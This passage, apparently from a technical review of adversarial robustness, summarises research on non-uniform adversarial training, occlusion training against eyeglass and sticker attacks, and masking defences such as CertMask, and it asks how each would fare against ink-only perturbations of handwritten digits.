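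and then train the network to classify the altered example correctly. If the matrix Ω is diagonal, a feature that changes alone may move by at most ε divided by its diagonal entry. That makes 1/Ω_ii the counterpart of f_i. They handle features that an attacker can't alter with a mask. Off-diagonal entries let the limits follow correlations, so that two features which normally rise together can do so in the altered examples too.

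They tested this on malware, credit applications and spam accounts. They knew the Windows malware attacks padded files with extra bytes, which affects only three groups among the 2,381 features, so one version of the training perturbed only those groups. It was usually the best version they compared, and all the non-uniform versions beat uniform training at the same average 2-norm.

For malicious PDF files, the limits came from correlations among harmless files. An ordinary network detected 11.1% of files altered by an attack called EvadeML. Uniform adversarial training raised this to 87.4% and non-uniform training to 92.9%, with almost the same accuracy on unaltered files. Most of the improvement therefore came from adversarial training itself.

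Erdemir and colleagues also used randomized smoothing to certify the spam detectors. This method classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. The table shows the share of samples they could certify.

| Noise used for the certificate | Uniform training | Non-uniform training |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for every feature | 51% | 62% |
| Matched to the correlations among legitimate accounts | 66% | 90% |

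Each row compares two networks on the same kind of perturbation, so non-uniform training helped. The columns are harder to interpret because the two rows certify different sets of changes. Erdemir and colleagues conclude that non-uniform bounds give better certification, but a higher rate in the second row may partly mean that its set contains fewer dangerous changes.

The same training would be easy to set up for changes restricted to ink, by setting f = x for each digit and running PGD within those limits. A network trained only this way might remain vulnerable to marks on the paper, so the defender would also have to train on unrestricted examples or clean the background. Beerens and Higham did not test any defences, and Erdemir and colleagues did not experiment on images.

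### Glasses, stickers and occlusion training

*Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) provides the best evidence for images that ordinary training can fail to protect against restricted attacks. They simulated the eyeglass-frame and stop-sign attacks digitally, gave the attacker full access to the network, and counted any wrong label as a success.

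On faces, the most robust version of adversarial training classified fewer than 40% of images correctly under strong eyeglass attacks, and fewer than 70% when the faces were unaltered. The accuracy of randomized smoothing fell below 20% even under fairly weak attacks. On stop signs, the accuracy of adversarial training stayed below 50% under the stronger attacks, while that of smoothing was slightly over 60%.

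Adversarial training helped against small changes spread over the whole face. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels, one adversarially trained network classified 73.6% of faces correctly, compared with 0% for a network without such training. The eyeglass attack alters far fewer pixels but can change each by much more, so it falls outside the range of changes that the training covered.

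Enlarging the perturbation ball is impractical. Standard adversarial training on faces made no progress with a budget of 16 levels. On traffic signs, a budget of 32 produced networks that misclassified more than 90% of unaltered images. Allowing large changes everywhere lets the attacker destroy the picture, leaving the network nothing to learn from.

Wu and colleagues instead trained on large changes in a small area. Their procedure slides a grey rectangle over each training image to find the position where it harms the classifier most, then runs PGD inside that rectangle, changing each pixel value by up to half the pixel range. The rectangles covered about 10% of a face image and 5% of a sign image. A faster version uses derivatives to shortlist positions.

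This training kept accuracy on attacked stop signs above 90%, or around 85% with the faster search. The stop-sign test used only 40 images, so each image accounts for 2.5 percentage points. The network still recognised all the unaltered stop signs, but its accuracy over all signs fell from 98.7% to about 95%. The training also protected against the eyeglass attack much better than the other methods did, even though glasses are not rectangular.

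An ink-only attack falls between the attacks that the two kinds of training cover. It changes about a fifth of a digit's pixels, by more than the usual budgets allow but by less than a sticker does, and those pixels form thin lines instead of a block. A network trained on rectangles might not resist it. Training against it would not require searching for a position, though, because the ink's location is known.

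### Hiding parts of the image

Another defence against stickers is to cover them. *CertMask*, the 2025 defence against a patch of known size in an unknown place, classifies many copies of the image, each with an opaque rectangle in a different position. The positions guarantee that at least k rectangles completely cover the patch, wherever it is. Those k copies contain none of the attacker's pixels, so the patch can't influence their labels.

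The table shows results for a vision transformer that has 84.8% accuracy on ImageNet without any defence. PatchCleanser is an earlier method that hides parts of the image in two rounds.

| Patch area | CertMask, unaltered images | CertMask, certified | PatchCleanser, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.1% | 77.6% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 84.5% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 84.5% | 74.0% | 59.0% |

The closest rival for 2% patches was MSGreedyCutout, with 64.9%. CertMask's formula for the number of rectangles also implies a lot of computation. For a 2% patch, which is about 32 pixels wide, the system has to classify 1,176 copies of each image if the rectangles are 48 pixels wide and k = 6.

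The voting rule leaves a gap in the guarantee. If the copies disagree and one label appears exactly k times, the system returns that label. Otherwise it returns the most common one. Suppose k is six and the six copies that hide the patch give the true label, as does a seventh that hides most of it, while all the others give the same wrong label. The true label then appears seven times, so the system returns the most common label, which is wrong. The certified rates therefore deserve some caution until a proof rules this case out.

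Even with a sound voting rule, CertMask's guarantee would not cover scattered changes to ink. It allows a patch of any shape, or several patches, but one rectangle must be able to cover everything the attacker changes. An MNIST digit can be 20 pixels tall, and an ink-only attack may alter pixels at both ends, so a rectangle large enough to cover them all would also hide the digit. The guarantee could still apply to an attacker who alters one short piece of a stroke, since a 2% patch on an MNIST image is about 4 by 4 pixels.

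Hiding random blocks across the image would also affect scattered changes. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Mask-Based Adversarial Defense Scheme*, train a network on images with random blocks blacked out, then classify 20 such versions of each new image and take the most common label. On CIFAR-10, hiding each block with 75% probability lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.2% to 82.7%. Under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.01, accuracy rose from 40% for the ordinary network to 85%.

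That test favours the defence because Xu and colleagues computed the attacks on the network without the random blocks, so the attacks weren't designed to overcome them. An informed attacker would look for a change that works on average over many random versions, as the sticker and eyeglass attacks do over many photographs. The blocks hide ink along with any changes to it, and a digit that loses three quarters of its strokes may be harder to recognise than a photograph that loses three quarters of its area.
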